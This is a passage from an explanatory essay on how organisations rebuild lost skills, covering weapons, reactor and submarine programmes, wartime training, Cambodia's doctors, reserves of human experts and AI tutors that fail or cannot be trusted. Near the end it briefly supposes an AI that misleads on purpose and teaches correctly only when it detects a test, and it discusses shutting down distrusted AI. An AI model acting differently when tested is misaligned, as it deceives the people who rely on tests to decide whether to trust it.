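The research organisation RAND studied the programme for the Ministry of Defence in 2011. It found that experienced designers had left during the gap, while the ministry had given up much of its own technical staff. The ministry also handed responsibility for the whole project to a contractor that had never managed the design and construction of a submarine, and the designers had trouble with new 3D drawing software. The yard recovered with help from Electric Boat, an American company that had kept building submarines and sent experienced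 designers and managers to Barrow from 2003.

The later boats were not built any faster. *Agamemnon*, the sixth, took about 12 years from keel-laying to commissioning, compared with nine and a half for *Astute*. This is weak evidence about skill, however, because in 2010 the government slowed the programme to keep the yard busy until work began on the next class of missile submarines. It accepted a higher price for the Astutes to avoid another gap in work.

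When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent Ukrainian forces many of its Stinger shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which the Pentagon had not bought for about 18 years. The manufacturer, Raytheon, had kept only a small production line going for foreign customers. Wes Kremer, a senior Raytheon executive, told the news site Defense One in 2023 that the company had brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new staff how to build the missile. The company used drawings made during Jimmy Carter's presidency and took old test equipment out of storage. It chose not to automate the work because that would have meant redesigning the missile's seeker and getting the new version certified.

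The US Army ordered Stinger missiles from Raytheon in May 2022 and expected to receive them in 2026. Raytheon needed about four years even though it had a working design, people who had built the missile before, and a customer that wanted it urgently.

| Programme | Gap | What had gone | Who taught or took over | Cost against first estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | More than 30 years | Builders and suppliers with reactor experience | The owners and Bechtel | More than double | About 7 years |
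| Flamanville 3 | 16 years | Welders and project managers with reactor experience | EDF, which still ran older reactors | About four times | About 12 years |
| Hinkley Point C | 23 years | Most of the construction workforce and supply chain | EDF, with experience from France | About double | 5 to 7 years |
| Astute, first three boats | 11 years between orders | Submarine designers and the ministry's own experts | Electric Boat | 1.5 times | 57 months |
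| Stinger | 18 years without a US order | Assembly workers and suppliers of some parts | Retired employees | No earlier estimate | About 4 years from order to delivery |

A longer gap does not reliably mean a larger cost overrun. Flamanville 3 followed a shorter gap than Vogtle or Hinkley Point C but went further over budget. Gaps may still add to costs. The programmes are too few and their products too different to rule this out, and other problems were clearly large enough to hide the effect.

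### What else went wrong

China had a large and busy nuclear industry when it built its two EPRs, so it had no lost skill to recover, yet the National Audit Office reports that each was five years late. A new and difficult design therefore seems able to delay even a well-practised industry by about five years. The French and Finnish reactors were more than ten years late. Lost skill might explain the additional delay, but so might China's different regulators, lower wages and a government that can clear obstacles faster.

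Jean-Martin Folz, a former car-industry executive who investigated the Flamanville 3 reactor for the French government in 2019, blamed its problems on unrealistic first estimates, a design that was not far enough advanced when construction began, poor organisation and safety rules that kept changing. He also described a general loss of skills, most visible in the welding. EDF had to repair many welds in the pipes that carry steam from the reactor, years after contractors had made them.

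Stuart Crooks, the managing director of Hinkley Point C, told staff in 2024 that British regulations had required 7,000 changes to the French design, which added 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. He also mentioned inflation, Covid, Brexit and the difficulty of restarting an industry after 20 years. EDF attributes the latest delay to the electrical and mechanical work. A company criticised for its costs is likely to prefer explanations that blame outside causes, but the project would have needed the extra steel however skilled its builders were.

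For the Stinger, getting parts may have been as hard as finding skilled workers, and retired assembly workers could not have solved the parts problem. Greg Hayes, then the head of Raytheon's parent company, told investors in 2022 that some components were no longer on sale and that engineers would have to redesign some of the electronics.

These causes can also contribute to one another. Experienced reactor builders would probably have refused to start with an unfinished design, or asked for a more realistic budget. The National Audit Office notes that when sponsors committed to Sizewell C, its designs and estimates were much more developed than those of Hinkley Point C or the French and Finnish projects had been at the same stage. The Sizewell C team could avoid the mistake only after it had been made at Hinkley. Lost skill therefore explains part of the unrealistic planning, but little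 of the design changes, regulation or shortages.

Several of these problems would be smaller for a hospital or law firm trying to do without AI. Reading scans, for example, doesn't require pouring concrete or waiting for a forge to make a reactor vessel. The closest parallels are losing the people who knew the work and the managers who knew how long it takes. Fogbank is probably a better guide to these losses than Vogtle, because GAO's dates make it possible to roughly separate the time spent relearning the process from the time spent on everything else, though the agency still needed a building before it could start.

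### The attempts that nobody finished

Fogbank, Vogtle, Flamanville 3 and the Astutes all worked in the end, but they don't show that an organisation can rebuild almost any capability if it is willing to wait and pay, because people write more about projects that finish. Auditors publish the final cost, engineers describe what they learned, and the next project's managers study both. An attempt that is abandoned early may leave little public record.

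The clearest documented American failure is the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, where two utilities were building a pair of reactors to the same design as Vogtle's and with the same contractor. The utilities had spent about $9 billion when they abandoned the project in 2017, after Westinghouse went bankrupt. A comparison that includes only Vogtle, which was finished, would miss that one of the two American projects failed.

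Most of Britain's attempts ended much earlier. According to the National Audit Office, Britain had four large nuclear projects in development at the start of 2017, not counting Hinkley Point C, and only Sizewell C was left by the end of 2022. Investors ended talks or left the market. The immediate reason was money, so these failures aren't direct evidence of whether British workers could have built the stations. But investors were wary partly because earlier stations had cost so much, and lost skill was one reason they were so expensive.

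An officially successful programme can also hide a failure. In the same audit that covered Fogbank, GAO examined the refurbishment of the B61 bomb, which the NNSA completed on schedule. The agency had tried and failed to make a new material for a critical part. It met its deadline only because the military relaxed some of its requirements, bombs taken out of service supplied the original material, and the government cut the number of bombs it wanted. The agency refurbished less than a third of the original number, at almost twice the cost per bomb. It had failed to develop something new rather than to relearn something old, but an agency could cover up a failed attempt at relearning in the same way.

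The published cases leave out many easy recoveries as well as many early failures, so a success rate calculated from them would mean very little. Many easy recoveries go unreported because GAO and the National Audit Office investigate programmes that are expensive, late or politically awkward. A company that reopens a production line in six months, with a few phone calls to former employees, also has no reason to publicise it.

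These cases also leave out most emergencies. The Navy kept its old warheads in service and replaced their ageing parts while it waited for new ones. France and Britain had other power stations, and the Royal Navy kept its older submarines at sea. These organisations could tolerate years of delay because they had working alternatives. Ukraine could not wait until 2026 for the Stingers that the Pentagon ordered in 2022, so it had to fight with missiles that the United States and its allies already had in stock.

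## How fast a few remaining experts can train many

Raytheon brought back retired employees to teach workers at one factory how to build the Stinger. A country that had to bring back a whole profession would want far more people than its remaining experts could teach directly, so their students would have to train others. How long that takes depends on how many experts are left, how many learners each can take on, how long the training lasts and how many graduates go on to teach.

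### Teachers who train teachers

An illustrative model with invented numbers shows how these things combine. A country has 1,000 experts in a skill and wants a million practitioners.

1. Each expert trains 5 people over 4 years.
2. Half of the graduates become teachers, and the rest go to work.
3. The old and new teachers each take another 5 learners, and so on.

Every teacher produces 2.5 new teachers and carries on teaching, so the number of teachers grows 3.5 times in each round.

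| Years | Teachers | Graduates in that round | All practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| 4 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 8 | 12,250 | 17,500 | 23,500 |
| 12 | 42,875 | 61,250 | 84,750 |
| 16 | 150,063 | 214,375 | 299,125 |
| 20 | 525,219 | 750,313 | 1,049,438 |

The last column includes the teachers. After n rounds it comes to

practitioners = experts at the start × (2 × 3.5ⁿ − 1)

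The country passes a million after 20 years, but it seems to make little progress for most of that time. After 12 years it has less than 9% of the people it wants. A government that judged the programme by its early output might well cancel it.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Change | Rounds | Years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20 |
| 100 experts at the start | 7 | 28 |
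| 10 learners for each teacher | 4 | 16 |
| Training takes 2 years | 5 | 10 |
| All graduates teach | 4 | 16 |
| One graduate in ten teaches | 12 | 48 |

The length of the training matters most, because the country has to wait for it in every round. Halving it saves ten years, while doubling class sizes saves four. Losing nine-tenths of the experts adds only eight years. The country also has to keep enough graduates in teaching. If they all went straight to work, the original experts would train 5,000 people every four years and need 800 years to reach a million. This mistake is tempting in an emergency, because everyone who can do the job is wanted at work immediately.

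The model is optimistic. It assumes that everyone finishes, but if only 79% did, as in Mathematica's trial of job training, the country would need a sixth round, or 24 years in total. The last experts in a fading skill are also likely to be old, and if all of them retired after teaching one round, the total would also be 24 years. Finally, the model assumes that pupils learn everything their teachers know. If each generation learned only 95% of it, the fifth would have 77% of the original skill (0.95⁵).

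#### Where AI tutors would help

An AI tutor could shorten the training. Students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment learned about a quarter more in the same time with AI. If that held for a whole course, the four-year course would take 3.2 years, and the total would fall from 20 years to 16. Alternatively, a tutor that took over half of each teacher's work could double class sizes to 10, which would also cut the total to 16 years. Doing both would cut it to just under 13.

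Saving less of teachers' time would help less. If the tutor took over a fifth of the work, each teacher could teach an average of 6.25 learners. The country would still need five rounds to reach a million practitioners, although it would end up with about 2.4 million.

If AI could teach the skill alone, a million people could start at once and finish together after four years, provided there were enough equipment and cases for them all to practise on. The trials so far give little support for this. In the mathematics studies that Strohmaier and colleagues pooled, learners gained much more where AI worked alongside a teacher than where it replaced one. A more modest use would be to build an AI tutor from recordings of the original experts' lessons and corrections, so that the fifth generation of learners could still check what they had been taught against what those experts said.

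### How American war factories trained people faster

In the summer of 1940, American arms production needed 350 more lens grinders, and the craft took five years or more to master. *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers* recounts how a new government service, Training Within Industry (TWI), dealt with the shortage, a case its director described in 1946. TWI's staff found that grinding a lens involved 20 operations, only a few of which needed great precision. They proposed teaching newcomers the 14 easier operations and having the existing grinders do only the other six. Experienced workers broke down each of the 14 and picked out the few points that determined whether it succeeded.

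This method cut training from years to months, according to Huntzinger's *The Roots of Lean*. Part of the saving came from better teaching and part from teaching less, and neither account separates the two. The method made better use of a few experts but did not produce more of them, because the newcomers could not make a precision lens by themselves or train the next generation of all-round grinders.

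The service knew about this limit. The War Manpower Commission's *More Production Through Training* (1943) estimated that an apprentice could gain a craftsman's experience in three or four years, but that a worker who began as a specialist and moved up one job at a time might need two or three times as long, and that many would never get there. It therefore recommended training a limited number of all-round mechanics through apprenticeships alongside the quick courses, and advised firms not to replace all-round workers with specialists. Industry was already short of craftsmen because it had trained too few apprentices in the previous ten years.

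Splitting up the work was very useful for staffing a factory, though. Training Within Industry's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant* describes a plant where the Wright Corporation expected to need 10,000 employees by January 1942, 8,000 of them in the machine shop. The company divided skilled jobs into production operations and forecast how many people each operation would need.

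A hospital with one remaining expert in reading blood films could similarly teach newcomers to recognise clearly normal films and pass the rest to the expert. That would work only if "clearly normal" is one of the easy judgements. The hospital would have to test this, because the expert would never see an abnormal film that a newcomer had mistaken for a normal one.

#### Teaching supervisors to teach

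TWI's staff first tried to advise factories individually, but there were too many. In November 1940 they published the principles of good instruction in a bulletin and expected plants to apply them on their own. According to *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers*, that failed too, because plants needed someone to show them exactly how to instruct. TWI then developed Job Instruction, a ten-hour course for supervisors. Three of its five sessions were spent on practice, and supervisors tried the method on their own workers between sessions.

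By September 1945 the service had issued just over a million certificates for this course. Including its courses on improving working methods and handling staff, the total was 1.75 million, though some people probably earned more than one. An instructor could qualify in 50 hours, so each round of training new instructors took weeks rather than the four years assumed in the model. The instructors taught a teaching method, which was easy to standardise, and the factories supplied the knowledge of the trade.

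In May 1943, 48% of the plants that reported results had cut training time by at least a quarter. By September 1945, all reporting plants had. Huntzinger presents this as a dramatic success, but the service collected the figures from plants it had helped and had no comparison group. A cut of a quarter is also much smaller than the lens grinders' improvement. In the model, it would reduce 20 years to 15.

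Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, provide a better test by tracing all 11,575 firms that applied to the programme and comparing those it trained with those it didn't. The two groups had performed similarly beforehand, and which firms missed out depended largely on which instructors were available nearby. Trained firms were 6% more productive than the others within a year and 27% more productive after ten years. These gains show that the programme improved how firms worked, but they come from all the courses together, so they don't show how much faster anyone learned a trade.

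Instructors were in short supply even though their course took only 50 hours. Because the programme lacked money and staff, 48% of the firms that applied received no training. Only 8% of the firms it did train had received any before 1943, more than two years after it began. To save time, the programme taught each instructor one course instead of all three. Most instructors were volunteers who went back to their regular jobs after teaching for a while. These shortages occurred despite the country being at the height of its industrial strength, with experienced workers in every trade it was trying to expand.

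### Cambodia's doctors after 1979

Cambodia had to rebuild its medical profession from almost nothing. The Khmer Rouge, which ruled from 1975 to 1979, tried to turn the country into a purely farming society, and many of the people who died under its rule were educated. *Evolution of policies on human resources for health* (Witter, Bertone and colleagues, 2017) reports that only 25 of 450 doctors survived and stayed in the country, and that 728 of 3,400 medical students returned. Cultural Survival's *Health Care in Cambodia* adds that another 20 doctors survived but left. The only medical school had lost all 19 of its professors, along with its books, blackboards, desks and laboratory equipment.

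The school reopened in 1980. Surviving doctors became its professors and administrators, students who had started before 1975 came back to finish, and doctors from Vietnam helped. Between 1980 and 1989 it graduated 494 doctors, about as many as in the 22 years before the Khmer Rouge took power. It also trained 1,019 medical assistants, a lower grade than doctor. Provincial schools trained assistant nurses and midwives in nine months, compared with three years for a full nurse. One health manager told Witter and colleagues that the slogan had been that people with more knowledge should train people with none, whatever the quality. The manager said this had at least put one or two trained staff in each local clinic.

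The teacher model fits these numbers well. Starting from 25 experts, it gives 588 practitioners after eight years, and Cambodia had about 520 doctors after ten years if nearly all of them stayed. The fit is partly luck, because the model leaves out the foreign teachers and half-trained students that Cambodia had, and it assumes a shorter course than a medical degree usually takes.

The profession regained its numbers in about ten years, but its quality took much longer to recover. In the 1980s students copied down lectures, memorised them and sat tests on the facts, with little supervised work on patients. Their textbooks were duplicated notes, few of them in Khmer, and much of the teaching followed a French model from the 1960s. Some people who had trained abroad ended up in administration because they spoke foreign languages, even though the country badly needed them to teach or treat patients.

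Witter and colleagues found that quality was still low in the early 1990s, when the priority was to fill gaps. *A Comprehensive Framework for Human Resources for Health System Development* describes a 1993 survey that counted 22,000 health workers in 59 categories. The workers varied in ability, and almost all were unregistered. Foreign donors shifted their focus from numbers to quality only from the mid-1990s.

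Some of the same problems remain. Cambodia now has five medical schools with 600 to 700 graduates a year, according to Yi, Duong and colleagues (2025) in *Strengthening Faculty Development through Regional and Global Collaboration*. But the schools depend on part-time teachers busy with their own patients, and still rely on large lectures and memorisation. The government began moving to more practical training in 2020 and planned to introduce the new curriculum in 2026. The country has 1.1 doctors per 10,000 people, compared with a regional average of 7.7. For a population of 17 million, that is about 1,900 doctors, roughly as many as the schools produce in three years. The figure may therefore be out of date or miss some doctors, or many graduates may not stay in practice.

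The loss of the original doctors can't explain all of this. Fighting continued into the late 1990s. Government health workers in the 1980s earned $3 to $5 a month, and Western governments gave little aid because the United Nations didn't recognise the regime. Lecture-based teaching may predate the Khmer Rouge. Still, new graduates who learned by memorising will tend to teach the next class the same way, and the model leaves out this copying loss.

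Outside teachers can interrupt the pattern. In 2023, instructors from Vietnam and the United States gave six short online workshops to staff at one Cambodian university, and 12 of the 13 part-time lecturers who attended then began teaching with patients' cases. Cambodia could ask for this help because other countries had kept their doctors, but if every country had handed the same work to the same kind of AI, there might be no experts left to ask.

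### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

Germany lost many of its scientists in the 1930s and many of its university buildings in the 1940s, so the effects of the two losses can be compared. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) estimates how much the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and the Allied bombing each affected the research output of university departments. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced it by 0.05, a quarter as much. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals persisted in the long run.

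This is hard to reconcile with the teacher model, in which losing 10% of the experts would delay reaching a million practitioners by only about four months if graduates arrived steadily rather than in batches. The German departments still had most of their staff and could hire replacements, yet they didn't catch up.

One likely reason is that a department has a limited number of posts, so its staff can't keep multiplying after a loss, as the teachers in the model do. Good scientists may also attract good colleagues and students, who go elsewhere once those scientists leave. And Waldinger measured research, which may depend heavily on a few exceptional people. A country that only needs competent chemists might recover sooner than one that needs new discoveries. His result is therefore a better guide to keeping the best people in a field than to training large numbers, but it does suggest that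 a government that can afford to protect either experts or laboratories, but not both, should choose the experts.

### How many people to keep in practice

The experts in all these cases survived by chance. A country that plans ahead can decide how many people should keep doing a job without AI, and the right number depends on what the country wants them for.

The remaining experts may have to do the work themselves until others are ready. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) links three quantities for organisations whose staff check automated work: the share of errors the checkers must catch, the skill the organisation keeps up, and the time it would need to train more people. Training that starts after a problem appears cannot protect decisions made before the training takes effect, so people already in practice have to cover that period. The hypothetical hospital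 laboratory needed 18 weeks to recover. If its neighbour could help for only 6, it would need enough competent technicians of its own to read the urgent films for the other 12.

An organisation can measure what this requires by planting known errors in the work, counting how many the checkers catch, and taking the training time from its own records. The same tests show whether the checkers are just agreeing with the machine. However, the method covers only errors specified in advance, and only cases where the organisation knows it has lost its usual means of checking.

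A reserve may also have to teach. The model gives a rough idea of its size. For a million practitioners within a given time, a country would need this many experts at the start:

| Time available | Experts needed |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 167,000 |
| 8 years | 42,600 |
| 12 years | 11,800 |
| 16 years | 3,340 |
| 20 years | 950 |

A small group of experts can keep a skill from dying out, but it is far too small for a country that needs the skill soon. Even a small group has to replace members who leave. A reserve of 1,000 people who each stay for 40 years has to recruit 25 a year.

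#### Who should work without AI, and how often

Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (2025), in *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, study a person who has AI some of the time and must otherwise do the task alone. They find that for some tasks the person should use AI whenever possible, and for others should avoid it even when it is available. The better choice depends on how often the task comes up, how fast the skill deteriorates, and how often the person has access to AI.

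Suppose the AI is unavailable a tenth of the time. A clerk who does a task 100 times a month will do it unaided about ten times, which may be enough practice. An engineer who does a task once a month will do it unaided about once every ten months. By then, on Tatel and Ackerman's averages, people have lost more than half the accuracy they gained from training, so the engineer has much more reason than the clerk to do some of the work by hand. If the AI becomes more reliable and fails only one time in a thousand, the clerk will also get only one unaided attempt every ten months, but would also need the skill less often.

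*Managing the Human Fallback* models a firm that gets less done today if it keeps its workers involved, but has more skilled workers later. A single worker can't use AI for everything and also stay in practice, but a profession can have most of its members use AI while a few regularly work without it.

*Position: Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities* (2026) proposes a similar idea, a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve. The paper argues that deskilling, combined with AI's development of abilities beyond those of any human expert (which it calls supersession), could leave people without power over the systems they depend on. The reserve is meant to preserve that power as well as insure against breakdowns.

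The proposal is more a research agenda than a finished plan, and it leaves open which threats to prepare for, how to measure the skills, and what policies would maintain them. Its name suggests the oil stockpiles governments keep for emergencies. Oil can simply be stored, but people in a reserve have to keep using their skills, preferably on real work, and somebody has to accept that the work will sometimes be slower or worse than the AI's.

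The US Naval Academy created a small reserve of this kind when it resumed teaching celestial navigation. The method is thoroughly documented, the instruments are cheap, and a sextant, though far less accurate than GPS, is good enough to cross an ocean. Because the Academy brought the course back while the Navy could still use GPS, students can check every position they calculate and learn without the pressure of an emergency. Few skills that people now hand to AI have all these advantages.

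### What a reserve is worth

A reserve pays for itself, on average, if

yearly chance of needing it × cost it would avoid > yearly cost of keeping it

Suppose a reserve of 25 people costs $5 million a year, at $200,000 each, and rebuilding the skill without it would cost $69 million, the overrun on Fogbank. The reserve is then worth keeping if the chance of needing it is above 5/69, or about 7% a year, which is roughly one emergency every 14 years. If the delay would cost another $200 million, the threshold falls to 5/269, or about 2% a year, which is slightly less than one emergency every 50 years.

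These thresholds assume that the reserve would prevent the whole loss and that its planners chose the right skill. Relaxing either assumption raises them.

| | Rebuilding only ($69 million) | Rebuilding and delay ($269 million) |
|---|---|---|
| One reserve that avoids the whole cost | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| One reserve that avoids half the cost | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| Ten reserves, any one of which might be needed | 72% | 19% |

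The last row applies when planners keep ten skills because they can't tell which they will need. Its percentages are the chance of needing any one of the ten in a year. At 72%, hardly any organisation would pay, so working out the threats matters a lot to the proposal.

The harm from delay usually determines the answer, and it is the hardest number to estimate. The Navy could keep its old warheads while it waited for Fogbank, but patients may die within days if a hospital can't read blood films. The yearly chance of needing the skill is almost as hard to estimate, because widespread dependence on AI is too recent to have a long record of failures. An organisation could still do the calculation in reverse and ask whether it really believes the chance is below 2%.

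For skills that people stopped using fairly recently, it would be cheaper to keep a list of former practitioners who agree to return. The Army's engineers regained many of their skills in a five-day course. At $500,000 a year, such a list with an annual refresher would be worth the money if the chance of needing the skills were above 0.7%, counting only the cost of rebuilding them. The list stops working as its members grow old, so it can serve while a reserve of younger people is set up, but it can't replace one indefinitely.

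### Guarding yesterday's skills

A reserve of experts preserves the skills people had when it was set up, but the work keeps changing. A doctor who still reads scans the way colleagues did in 2020 may be no help with a scanner released in 2035. Reserves also tend to attract people who love the old way of working, so an organisation could end up paying to preserve old methods rather than skills it can use.

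Part of the answer is to have the reserve practise on current work. If its members read a random tenth of this year's scans without AI, they have to keep up with new equipment and diseases, and comparing their results with the AI's shows how far they have fallen behind. Old skills can also be enough in an emergency, as navigating by sextant is. When a country's AI systems have failed, its people need a service that works, even if it is slower and handles fewer cases than before.

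Supersession is harder to deal with. If AI finds a way to run a power grid that no engineer has ever understood, there is no earlier skill to preserve, and engineers who know only the old methods may be unable to run the new grid. They would have to learn the new method while the AI still works, if the AI can explain it, or the grid's owners would have to pay to keep the equipment that lets people run it the old way. Either choice has to come before the AI fails, while the people making it can still see both the old grid and the new one running.

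## When the AI that would teach is unavailable or untrusted

An AI tutor can help people relearn a skill only if it still works when they need the skill. This is the basis of a common objection to the optimistic reply:

1. People need their unaided skills most when AI fails, or when they can no longer trust it.
2. The plan for regaining those skills quickly relies on AI to teach them.
3. So the failure that creates the need also takes away the teacher.

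The plan is circular only if one failure stops both the AI that did the job and the AI that would teach it. In the hypothetical hospital laboratory, the supplier of the software for reading blood films went out of business, but the technicians could still have learned from another company's chatbot. The objection also matters less if the AI was only meant to assist a human teacher. On the earlier estimate, losing the AI tutor would then delay the laboratory by about two and a half weeks. If no human could teach the course either, the technicians would have only books and old slides.

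How much people can still do therefore depends on what has failed.

| Case | Surviving teachers and records | Time available | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short outage | Everything except the AI | Hours or days | Too short for relearning, so people already in practice have to cover |
| Deliberate shutdown | Human teachers, archives and ordinary software | Almost none if sudden, months if phased | Relearning can work if training starts before the shutdown |
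| AI that runs but may teach wrongly | Human teachers, archives and the AI | Often long, but mistakes may do harm before anyone notices | Works for skills with a quick, clear check, but is risky for others |
| Long loss of chips, power or network | Human teachers, paper, and local copies while machines and power last | Days for essential services, longer for others | Works only if people have prepared for it |

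### A short outage

If an AI service is down for a day, people won't have time to relearn a skill, with or without a tutor, so the work depends on how well they can already do it.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* simulates organisations whose staff use an automated checker to help them find errors. With the weakest of three checkers, they catch 86.8% of errors while it works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the best one, they catch 99.3% while it works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped giving its staff routine practice. The percentages depend on the values the modellers chose, so they don't predict how large the drop would be in a real workplace.

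An organisation can get through a short outage in other ways, such as postponing decisions, suspending the service, calling in outside experts or telling staff to be more suspicious. In the simulation, the least practised staff catch 21.5% of errors when they wrongly flag 5% of sound work, and 50.6% when they wrongly flag 20%. A laboratory could do the same by sending every doubtful blood film to a neighbouring laboratory, as long as that laboratory can handle the extra films.

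Whether to start a training course during an outage depends on how long outages usually last. If they come and go at random, an organisation in the model has no more reason to train during one than at any other time. If an outage one week tends to be followed by another the next, training should begin at once. Managers may not know on the first day which kind of outage they face.

Some American rules require people to stay in practice. A licensed nuclear reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. These rules don't necessarily require practice without automation. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found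 that the Federal Aviation Administration was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew manually.

### A deliberate shutdown

A government or company might stop trusting AI systems and switch them off while they still work. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that drastic shutdowns would themselves cause severe harm. Losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply-chain catastrophe, and losing power could stop life-support equipment. People might then have very little time to relearn skills, even if every teacher and textbook had survived.

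But whoever orders a deliberate shutdown can choose when it happens, and can sometimes do it in stages. If the hospital laboratory needs 18 weeks to recover, the hospital could begin training now and switch off the software in week 18. Until then, the AI could help teach if someone competent checked its lessons. Waiting makes sense only if leaving the AI on for 18 weeks is less dangerous than switching it off today.

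A reserve of skilled people that covers the work after a sudden shutdown has to allow for those who leave before the first trainees are ready. Suppose a hospital needs 10 skilled people at all times, loses 10% of them each month to exhaustion or other jobs, and gets its first trainees in the fifth month. To have 10 left in the fourth month, it has to start with

10 / 0.9³ = 13.7

or 14 people. The method comes from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

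Another AI model might be able to teach, depending on why people stopped trusting the first. If the fault came from one company's latest update, a copy from before the update might be safe. If it came from training methods or data that many companies share, changing supplier would not help much. Running the distrusted model on a private computer would not help either, because it would still have the same flaws.

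### An AI teacher that may be wrong

An AI tutor that teaches wrongly can do more harm than one that has stopped working, because learners may not realise that anything is wrong. *EduWild* (2026), a paper on chatbots that teachers set up for their classes, lists possible faults such as congratulating a pupil for answering that 7 × 8 = 54 or rejecting a valid proof because it differs from the model answer. Most adults would notice the first mistake, but someone learning to read blood films from scratch lacks the knowledge to notice a similar mistake in that subject.

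Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, measured how often learners notice a chatbot's errors. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make particular factual errors. The 177 participants could use an online textbook and a search engine while working through practice problems. They could report mistakes with a button under each of the chatbot's answers, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

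Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that participants had, on average, about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. The study was not a fully randomised trial, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap. The errors were deliberate, so the results indicate what happens when a chatbot is wrong, but not how often a good one would be wrong.

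Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That strategy works for someone out of practice but not for someone who never had the skill. Others assumed the chatbot was right, especially when the topic was new to them. The errors did more harm to people with less prior knowledge. Li suggests that learners grasp the basics before using chatbots, but a country using AI to bring back a lost skill would be teaching mostly beginners.

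Changing the chatbot's style helps only a little. A later study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that shorter answers made faulty reasoning easier to spot but did not lead people to consult other sources more. A chatbot that always expresses doubt doesn't help people tell which answers to check. In the study, people accepted fewer wrong answers from such a chatbot, but the effects on learning were mixed.

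Mistakes that sound reasonable are the most worrying. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams. In one case, the model invented birds and fishes in a question about who owned dogs and cats, which a student would probably notice. In six others, it left out the fact that a common measure of correlation also suits ranked data, and a student could finish the course without learning this.

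Learners might do better by comparing notes. If each of 10 learners independently had a 15% chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one would notice is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80%

But a convincing mistake is likely to fool most beginners in the same way, so their chances of catching it are not really independent. One retired practitioner reading the lessons might find more errors than all 10 learners.

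#### Skills that check themselves

A bad teacher does less harm when the result of the work shows whether the lesson was right. Learners can see whether a repaired pump moves water, a radio makes contact, or a program passes its tests. A wrong instruction will waste their time and perhaps parts, but they will know that something is wrong.

In diagnosis and structural safety, a wrong lesson can go unnoticed. Most patients with a minor illness get better whatever the doctor decides, and a badly designed building can stand for years. Suppose a wrong lesson leads engineers to put up 20 buildings, each with a 1% chance of collapse every year. The chance that all 20 are still standing is 82% after one year (0.99²⁰) and 37% after five. By then the engineers may have taught the same method to others.

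Many skills are somewhere in between. A pump may run today and fail next month because of a badly fitted seal. Water can look clean and still carry bacteria, which a laboratory culture would reveal within a day or so. Organisers can sometimes add such a check to a skill that lacks one. For example, engineers can load a sample beam well beyond what it will carry in use, and a hospital can test trainees on old cases with confirmed diagnoses.

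Such a test has to count false alarms as well as misses, because a trainee who called every blood film abnormal would miss nothing. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* recommends a standard measure of how well someone tells good from bad:

d′ = z(share of abnormal films caught) − z(share of normal films wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 5% becomes −1.645, 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.282. A trainee who catches 90% of abnormal films and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones scores 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.93. A trainee who catches 50% and also wrongly flags 5% scores 0 + 1.645 = 1.645. A test with 100 abnormal and 100 normal films measures the score with a standard error of about 0.25, so it would easily distinguish these two trainees.

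The hospital could give the AI the same test before letting it teach. The test must use films the AI has never seen, and a person or laboratory procedure must have established the right answers independently. Testing gives less protection against an AI that misleads people on purpose, because it might teach correctly whenever it detected a test.

### A long loss of chips, power or network

A long network outage would cut people off from AI models in distant data centres, but their own computers would still work. If the power supply failed, they could run those computers only with generators or solar panels. If the supply of new chips stopped, existing machines would keep working until they wore out.

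The best reply to the circularity objection is to store an AI tutor before it is needed. Anyone can download an open-weight model, along with textbooks and manuals, and run the model offline. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a few models on a USB stick in case civilisation collapses. In *How to run an LLM on your laptop*, Willison (2025) repeats his half-joking description of them as a "weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia" that could help him restart society.

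#### What a stored tutor needs

Gemma 4 31B, the open-weight Google model that matched human tutors in Northcutt and colleagues' trial, would be a reasonable choice. Google estimates that the full version needs 69.9 GB of graphics memory. A compressed version, which stores each number in 4 bits instead of 16, needs 17.5 GB, plus more for the text of the conversation. The smallest Gemma 4 model takes about 1 GB and runs on a phone, which a small solar panel can charge.

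Google offers compressed versions that it says perform almost as well as the originals, though it doesn't measure how well they teach. Speed may also matter. In Northcutt and colleagues' mathematics sessions, students sent more messages when the AI replied faster, and those who sent more messages got more practice problems right and tended to improve more. These are only correlations, but a model that takes a minute to answer on an old laptop could well teach less effectively than the same model in a data centre.

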